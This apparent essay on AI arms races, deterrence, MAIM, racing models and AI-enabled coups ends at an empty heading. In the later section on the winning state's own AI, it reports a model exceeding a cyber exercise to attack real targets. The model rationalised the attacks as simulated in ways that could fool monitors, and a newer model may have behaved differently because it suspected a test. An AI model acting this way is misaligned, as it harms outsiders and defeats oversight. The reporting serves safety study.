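In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a major power has been prohibitively expensive but not physically impossible. The important number is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of neutralising each extra weapon relative to the cost of building it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as its rival to keep up. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, building interceptors would make sense.

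Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, mostly by automating engineering and administrative work. A country with a large AI lead could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in space. A rival could add more missiles, but each might cost more to build than to counter.

The figures in the article do not quite support such a dramatic reversal. In the interceptor example, the cost falls by a factor of 100. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, before allowing for decoys and misses. Pimpale also uses two rocket companies' accounts to show how much of their spending AI might automate. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of the total. Eliminating all of it would cut costs by a factor of two or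 three, so a tenfold saving would also require much cheaper production. AI might achieve this too, and the basic point about relative costs is sound.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a first strike alone too uncertain to justify the risk, and missile defence alone too expensive and slow to build. But a strike that destroyed most of a rival's weapons might succeed if defences could stop the rest. A leader could also avoid a direct attack and make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, though no one knows exactly which demand would trigger one.

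The essay applies these arguments separately to different countries:

- The United States probably could not disarm China, because China can use its own AI to improve its forces.
- Russia has a large and varied arsenal but little ability to compete in AI. It might eventually collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, without losing a war.
- Smaller nuclear powers are easier to disarm and often depend on other countries for trade.

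On this view, nuclear weapons give a country time to strengthen its deterrent, but that time is of little use to a country without an AI industry. In the short run, a country would still not need to match its rival's technology to deny it absolute security, though it might lose that ability if it stayed behind indefinitely. The prediction about Russia is the least convincing, because North Korea has been poor and isolated for decades and its government has not fallen.

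A commenter on the essay points out that an AI might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side because it could rebuild from surviving copies. The author replies that leaders with an automated economy and safe shelters might also care less about protecting civilians. Either attitude would weaken deterrence even if the enemy's weapons remained intact, because the threat of retaliation works only if it endangers something the attacker values.

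### Whether rivals could adapt in time

Much of this disagreement is about speed. If AI finds new ways to threaten an arsenal faster than its owner can protect it, the owner will be vulnerable for a while even if a good countermeasure exists. The Cold War offers a partial precedent, since the United States was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines. Lieber and Press say that during some periods it trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. But Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to carry out a splendid first strike, because the Soviet Union had other nuclear forces too.

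*AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, shows how much worse this problem could become. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, the following decade would bring a century of ordinary progress. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. These submarines take a long time to replace. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the submarine is meant to serve until late in the century.

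The OpenAI paper offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. It also reports the contrary view that AI could slow science by helping researchers get good predictions from bad theories. Even after discovering how to detect submarines, an attacker might still have to build detectors and deploy them across the ocean. Its rivals would probably see them and have some time to respond.

The more dangerous possibility is a software breakthrough that makes much better use of data a country already collects. Winter-Levy thinks rivals might not notice such a breakthrough. A cautious attacker might still take years to trust its new system and prepare a strike, but a rival that did not know it was vulnerable would have no reason to use those years to protect itself. A large AI lead is therefore most likely to threaten deterrence if it arrives quickly, works through existing equipment and stays secret.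 Even then, I think a complete disarming strike on Russia or China is unlikely, though a small arsenal with few hiding places could be in real danger.

### Security from other means of mass harm

A country that overcame nuclear deterrence would still be vulnerable to other weapons that could kill millions of people. Fearon expects the more serious effect of AI on physical security will be to help individuals and small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons. If anyone could design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Fearon is slightly less worried about governments, because they have to fear retaliation and the infection of their own populations.

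A nuclear arsenal is a finite set of targets, and building one takes scarce materials and large facilities. But a country trying to prevent biological attacks may not know who its enemies are, so it cannot disarm them all in advance or reliably threaten them with retaliation. It needs different defences. After an exercise about an AI-enabled viral threat, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues proposed better biological surveillance and early warning, and monitoring of proliferation, in *Infinite Potential* (2026). None of these requires a lead over other countries, and some would work better with other countries' help.

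*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state could turn to an engineered pathogen if it could no longer rely on its nuclear weapons. The threat would be less believable because the pathogen might spread back to the state that released it, but this would not make it less dangerous. A state that used its lead in AI to neutralise its rivals' missiles could therefore give them a reason to develop weapons that are harder to find.

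## What rivals would do before the advantage was complete

Even if an AI lead would eventually make a state secure against any rival, it gives no such security while it is still growing. Rivals can use that time to steal the leader's technology, sabotage its data centres or start a war. The fear of losing may also push every competitor to take risks with its own AI. Some advocates of an American victory accept that this period will be dangerous and argue that a big lead is the best way to get through it.

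### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He argues that once China's leaders understand the stakes, they could build power plants faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. On this view, American restraint would not prevent a race.

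A lead would also give the leading country time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power into research on keeping AI under control. If the lead were only two months, neither side would dare to slow down. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful, because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much they could gain by breaking it. He argues that the democracies should instead get ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else, as the United States did with nuclear weapons.

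The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. The United States negotiated the nonproliferation treaty with its main rival, the Soviet Union, which already had a large arsenal and kept it. The treaty held back only newcomers. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack first, and then either China accepts American rules or its government can be overthrown without intolerable harm. The plan also needs an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

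The current version of the argument is more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. But as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei would have democracies slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that those projects would take risks American companies avoid and, if nothing went wrong, would let China dominate the democracies militarily.

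In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) opposes any slowdown. China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

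Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the American lead is supposed to be in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and a lead in models might last only until the next release. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could give China a reason to act before it was too late. This is the most serious objection, because it applies even if everything else in the plan goes well and the United States gets the long lead that would give it time to be careful.

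Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues debate whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI. If it lies in the ambiguous period, hurrying through might be safer, which is another argument for speed. But a faster shift in power also gives a declining state more reason to fight, so hurrying would reduce the overall danger only if it made the period much shorter.

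### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the argument for racing and try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. Their title refers to proposals for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A US congressional commission on China recommended such a programme in 2024. The part of their argument that concerns war runs as follows:

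1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires progress so sudden that no one else can keep up, and so powerful that it overcomes nuclear deterrence.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.
3. A rival will therefore see a project that is close to success as a threat to its survival.
4. The rival has to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it will be helpless.
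5. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories may seem less dangerous to the rival than letting the project finish.

Advocates of racing to superintelligence have to assume that it would be decisive, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable, and that other states understand its importance, since otherwise there would be nobody to race. They should therefore also expect rivals to consider attacking.

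Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of the trap and reject them all. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many people. Or rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

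Preventing rivals from stealing the leader's work protects its lead, but it also gives them more reason to use force, because it removes their easiest alternative to war. Katzke and Futerman also mention a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

The first way out deserves more attention than they give it. A state that only wants to avoid defeat has no reason to race against rivals who have not noticed the possible advantage. But Kissinger thought that any power would seek absolute security if it could have everything it wanted. A state with that aim might race because its rivals had not noticed, and it would face little danger of attack until they did. The trap therefore applies more reliably to states that fear defeat than to those that seek absolute security.

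The fifth step is the weakest. A rival with good reason to stop a project may have no good way to do it. An attack would have to destroy enough to remove the lead, and the victim would have to choose not to escalate. Katzke and Futerman suggest cyberattacks, conventional weapons and even small nuclear weapons, but a country might reasonably doubt that it could hit the American mainland and keep the war limited.

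### Whether each side can trust the other to hold back

If racing is so dangerous, states should prefer that nobody race. They might still do it, depending on which of two games they are playing. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, which is another name for the Stag Hunt. Their payoffs look like this, with the American payoff first in each cell:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
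| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so the problem is only to convince each other that they will both hold back.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the RAND researchers Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon analyse the race as a different game. Changing one payoff is enough to show the difference. Suppose that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2:

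| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true of China. They end up with a payoff of 1 each, although they could have had 10 each if both had held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back has the best opportunity to race. An agreement would need penalties, or a way to catch cheating early enough that the cheater gained nothing.

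The dispute is therefore about what a state would get by racing alone. Suppose a clean victory is worth 20, and a race that ends in war or loss of control is worth nothing. Against a restrained rival, racing is worth more than 10 only if the chance of a clean victory is better than even. Katzke and Futerman's payoff of 2 would mean a 10% chance. Readers who accept their account of the dangers will see a trust dilemma, while those who expect a quick and safe victory will see a prisoner's dilemma.

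How much a state values victory matters as much as its odds of winning. A state content with relative security gains little from winning, since mutual restraint already gives it most of what it wants, but a state that wants absolute security can get it only by winning. The same technology and risks could therefore put one government in a trust dilemma and another in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither could easily tell which kind of government it was facing.

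In a trust dilemma, how much trust a state needs before it holds back depends on the payoffs, and it may need a lot. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that China will, which supports their claim that checks on compliance could be far from perfect. But in another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will race. Holding back would be safer only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same.

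The example leaves out war and the other dangers of racing. If these raised the total risk to 50%, the United States would need to be only a little more than 50% sure. How much checking an agreement needs depends heavily on how dangerous governments think the race is, and they may disagree.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technologists Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), no state bids for sole control of superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might corrupt a training run with a covert cyberattack or, if that failed, bomb the data centre. The three writers believe the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position.

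MAIM amounts to a claim that all four conditions for the quest to backfire will hold. In particular, rivals must be able to see what the leader is doing in time to stop it. They need to know where the large data centres are, roughly what is happening inside them, and whether AI systems have taken over enough of the research to start an intelligence explosion. Under the proposal, states would therefore share some information about their data centres. They would also build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and tell each other how they would escalate.

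In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, the United States is the leader and China is the rival.

| Premise | Probability | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons may still protect it, and its leaders may not take the idea seriously |
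| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% | It may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
| The US backs down | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move the work to bunkers and scattered sites |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what would happen. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. On Delaney's numbers, the threat is not much more likely to restrain the leader than to produce an open-ended conflict between two nuclear powers.

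Delaney and Peter Wildeford had already criticised the idea in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the changes it would need in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A common complaint is that there is no clear threshold for rivals to enforce. A nuclear attack is obvious, but AI research becomes automated gradually. The leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

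Delaney fairly replies that ambiguity can deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do before it gets shot down, but Russia would probably send more if it knew that nothing would happen. China could also begin with a minor cyberattack, leaving time to negotiate before doing anything worse. However, ambiguity also makes it easier to make mistakes.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each would also watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and one misreading could start a war. A state that finished its superintelligence before the attack came might also be able to prevent the attack.

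The feasibility of sabotage depends heavily on the number of targets. Delaney considers computing power fairly easy to sabotage because it is now so concentrated. Delaying the leading project by six months might not require destroying hundreds of sites, but stopping American AI for good probably would. MAIM could therefore delay a determined state more easily than it could keep that state from trying again.

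Someone who wants MAIM to work should prefer data centres that rivals can spy on and damage, because successful cyberattacks make missile strikes unnecessary. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity as a possible policy. States would then be protecting peace by agreeing to stay vulnerable, which is close to Kissinger's idea of relative security.

In the Cold War, each side was safe from a first strike because the other could not carry one out successfully, so Mazarr instead wants countries to hide, scatter and harden their AI facilities and promise not to attack each other's. Once in place, this protection would probably be more stable than MAIM. But a leading country that hardened its data centres would also be taking away its rival's last chance to stop it, and the rival could not be sure that the purpose was only defensive.

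### Whether anyone would attack

There have been many preventive wars, but none between countries with large nuclear arsenals. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they say it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. A data centre looks less threatening than a missile, and a government would have to explain to its own people why it was risking their lives over a data centre.

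Despite these doubts, a rival might still attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and an imminent superintelligence might seem a worse threat. China could also act against Taiwan, which it claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make that dispute more dangerous. Delaney points out that attacks on American AI facilities would seem less extraordinary if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney also thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot hope to compete in AI.

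The leader could also attack the follower. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. In September 2026 Stokes called for agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes the proposal as a call to begin preparing drills.

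Stokes did not recommend an immediate attack. In *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* ("A former Obama administration official thinks it is time to consider"), the French site Developpez.com quotes the warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that hitting data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news portal China.com put the accusation of recklessness in its headline.

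Such planning has some value, since officials who have thought about a strike in advance may see more clearly why it is a bad idea. But the Chinese reaction illustrates the security dilemma. An exercise that an American analyst considers prudent gives Chinese planners a reason to protect their data centres, and perhaps to prepare strikes of their own. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

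A war could also begin with a mistake. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The incident had nothing to do with a race for superintelligence, but a false report that a Chinese laboratory had started an intelligence explosion would be harder to check than one about a ship, which sailors can board and search. Officials might also think they had less time to check it.

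Open attacks on data centres therefore seem unlikely at any given moment, at least between the United States and China. Theft and cyberattacks are much more likely because states already carry out both and can deny them. A leader might have to put up with years of such intrusions, and each side would have to judge whether each one was ordinary spying or the start of something worse.

### Cutting corners on safety

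Competitors can harm each other without any attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that building a powerful AI system is faster and easier without making sure it is safe, so a race rewards whoever takes fewer precautions. Racing also takes time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the two sides to share what they learn. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

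Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise a disaster follows, worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

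Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses precaution s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Winning in that way would be worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or

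s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can safely take precautions up to this level, or up to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. When enmity is complete, s equals Δ, so the leader can use its whole lead for safety, but no more. This is Amodei's rule for how much the democracies can slow down. The model also supports Aschenbrenner's point that a longer lead allows more caution. But halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. If the lead is 0.2, the chance of avoiding disaster is 20% when e is 1 and can be 40% when e is 0.5. Making rivals less afraid of each other's success also doesn't give them a new reason to attack, which a longer lead might do.

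The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The next table assumes complete enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if teams know no one's capability, even their own | Average risk if teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. Knowing about rivals' progress also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is just ahead can see exactly how much precaution it has to cut to win, whereas a team without this knowledge only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting a precaution. Knowledge increases the danger more when enmity is lower. If a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to a team as its own, two teams without this knowledge will take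 every precaution, and the risk falls to zero.

This result doesn't necessarily count against MAIM, which needs states to see each other's progress, because the model contains no sabotage and no agreements. In the model, a team can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how much to cut safety. Governments that wanted inspectors to confirm that nobody was racing, without also revealing how far behind a rival was, would have to design inspections carefully.

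The percentages depend on the assumption that precautions matter as much as skill, so they are not forecasts. If capability varied twice as much, two teams that knew nothing would again take every precaution, even with complete enmity. The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, although customers and generals both want AI that does what they tell it. The model is more useful for showing that close races, many competitors and strong hostility all increase the risk.

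It is hard to say how many teams are now in the race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Only a few could afford the largest data centres, but several of those are American. Competition between these companies may already create much of the pressure that people attribute to China. The US government could reduce that part of the risk by regulating its own companies without China's consent, although it would have to believe China was far enough behind.

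### Whether China is racing

The United States often describes itself as in a race, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that China is racing towards superintelligence. They do not see the level of secrecy and control over technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders do not talk or behave in public as though they were trying to get there first. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in an industry that benefits from it.

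According to CNAS, AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that more of the influential people in China doubt that current language models will lead to superintelligence.

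Most of this evidence concerns what China says and does in public. A government that had decided to race might keep quiet about it, especially if it was short of chips and afraid of sabotage. The lack of a visible effort is still some evidence that China is not racing, because Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a project of the necessary size would be hard to hide. The United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race for survival either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips, including to China.

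If China is not racing, the case for a rushed American effort is much weaker, since the United States would have more time to be careful than Aschenbrenner feared. A rushed effort could also start a race, because China's leaders may feel compelled to compete if they come to believe that the Americans are racing. American officials would then cite the Chinese programme as proof that they had been right. According to CNAS, however, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

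## What would still threaten the winner

Suppose one state comes through this period with every foreign rival disarmed. No other country can resist or punish it, so seeking absolute security has not backfired in the way Kissinger described. But actors other than foreign governments might still threaten the state's survival.

### The AI that won

People who argue for racing to superintelligence assume that it could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power. Katzke and Futerman point out that the country that built it is also a great power. If its government lost control of the system, so that people could no longer correct or stop it when it acted against their intentions, the country would be as helpless as its rivals. A large nuclear arsenal can also destroy a superpower, but people choose its targets, whereas an AI that could run a war would have to make many decisions faster than people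 could check them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control becomes both more likely and more damaging if superintelligence is decisive, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A decisive system has to beat other countries' best AI as well as their armies, which suggests that it improved extremely fast. Methods that controlled one generation might then fail on the next, and there would be hardly any time to invent new ones. A winner that had cut corners on safety during the race would face an even greater risk.

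The government that owns the AI has advantages that a foreign enemy lacks. It controls the chips and the electricity, it can test the system before using it, and it can divide the work among several systems so that none can do everything. But these precautions get weaker once the government gives its AI access to weapons, factories and communications, which it would probably have to do to win. A monopoly also means that no other country has an AI good enough to help if something goes wrong.

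No current AI system could defeat a superpower, but tests show how hard it is to be sure that a system will respect its limits. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to attack an unrelated software project. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

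Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation, giving the model more and more evidence that its target was a real outsider. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked just as often when left to carry on with the task. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would do harm.

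Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that the target was part of the simulation. The researchers found many clearly invalid arguments in the models' answers, all supporting this convenient conclusion. They add that such reasoning can mislead systems that monitor for bad behaviour, because it makes an attack look permissible.

The model was trying to finish an assigned task, not to seize power, and the institute had deliberately made the test conditions permissive. The result should still worry any government that plans to depend on AI for its survival. Asking a system what it would do is the easiest way to check it, and here the answers predicted its behaviour poorly. Observing its behaviour may not be enough either. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected it was in a test.

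In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, with safeguards and training contributing less. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

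Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report. METR had much more access when it wrote *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

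A state that had just disarmed a superpower could not count on its AI being too weak to threaten it. The state's safety would depend entirely on the safeguards and training that METR found less convincing.

### Insiders and the guard dilemma

Someone must control even a perfectly controllable AI, and rulers have usually had more to fear from their colleagues than from foreigners. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied every authoritarian leader who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process, and the cause was clear in 303 cases.

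| How the leader fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A dictator who had disarmed every other country would therefore have removed the direct cause of about one in twenty falls from power. That figure understates the importance of foreign threats, since foreign governments supported some of the coups and uprisings. More invasions might also have succeeded if dictators had not kept armies, though those armies made many of the coups possible.

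The guard dilemma is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is usually strong enough to depose that ruler. Keeping the force too weak to mount a coup may also leave it too weak to stop one. Rulers have tried to solve this problem by setting up rival guards, moving commanders around and promoting relatives, but these measures tend to make the force worse at fighting.

The danger from the guards also restrains the ruler. No higher authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and the dictator's allies. In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the allies' only real protection against a dictator who wants more power is the threat of a coup. Because they can't be sure that a coup would succeed, they may let a small power grab pass. A dictator who gets away with several power grabs may become too strong to remove, as Stalin did. Svolik notes that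 inner circles rarely overthrow such rulers. A foreign invasion toppled Saddam Hussein, an uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

AI could let a ruler reach this position much faster. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. In 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days after his army refused to keep using force against protesters, whereas an army of machines built to obey him would have kept firing.

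Davidson and colleagues identify three ways advanced AI makes coups easier. Leaders could replace the people they depend on with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a small group could keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

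An illegal order is harder to carry out when it needs many people's cooperation. Suppose it has to pass through 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI system with the same 10% chance of refusing replace them, the copies will probably all respond alike, so the chance that they all obey is about 90%. The ruler would no longer have to rely on guards with their own ambitions or doubts, but anyone else who got control of the system would have the same advantage.

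The winner of an AI race might be safe from other states and still lose its own government. Katzke and Futerman argue that in the United States, the few people who controlled a decisive AI system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of those few people.

An obvious remedy is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions. This partly conflicts with the need to keep AI under control, because a system that disobeys its operators is dangerous if its principles are mistaken. But a system could refuse to help with a coup and still let people switch it off. The harder problem is that anyone who can retrain the system can remove the refusal, so no one should be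 able to retrain it alone. Davidson and colleagues also want outside checks for secret loyalties, and want several parties to have access to the most powerful systems.

A coup could also bring back the danger of an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, because they can't easily use other people to monitor it. They may therefore make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself.

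### Individuals with cheap means of mass harm

A government that trusted both its AI and its officials could still lose a city to an attacker it had never heard of. Fearon argued that, among billions of people, a few would use an engineered pathogen as a weapon if they could. Bostrom generalises this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white or grey, representing inventions with good or mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

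Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which atomic bombs are easy to make. Real bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. If common materials had been enough, almost anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city, and no treaty between governments would have prevented it. Physicists could not have known in advance that bombs would be hard to build.

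The hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce something like this, and that civilisation will then almost certainly be devastated unless it has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't police their populations closely enough to prevent every serious crime, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly themselves.

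A state that dominated the world would have solved much of the coordination problem, since it could ban a dangerous material everywhere and inspect every laboratory. It would also have ended the danger, which Bostrom discusses separately, that rival states would see an advantage in striking first. But disarming governments would not change the motives of individuals, and policing them well enough might be extraordinarily hard.

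Suppose one person in 100 million tries to cause a catastrophe each year. With eight billion people, that is 80 attempts a year. A police force that stopped 99% of them would miss one about every 15 months. To keep the chance of even one success in a century below 10%, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000.

Bostrom gives an example of what that level of prevention might involve. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officials respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output. He does not recommend building it now, and he recognises that a tyrant could use such a system to make resistance impossible. It would also be valuable to anyone planning a coup, so a government that used it to guard against lone attackers would have more to fear from its own security service.

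There may be no black ball, or the winner may find a good defence against each one. Better ventilation and quick vaccines would make a pathogen less deadly without anyone having to watch the person who released it. A state with superintelligence would presumably be better at developing such defences than any government today, but it might still struggle with threats that spread faster than it could respond.

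AI itself might become one of the cheap technologies that threaten the winner. If software kept improving at the recent pace Sytsma cites, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 100 in five years. The winner would have to indefinitely control who owned chips, keep its discoveries secret, or keep its own AI far enough ahead to defeat everyone else's.

### New rivals

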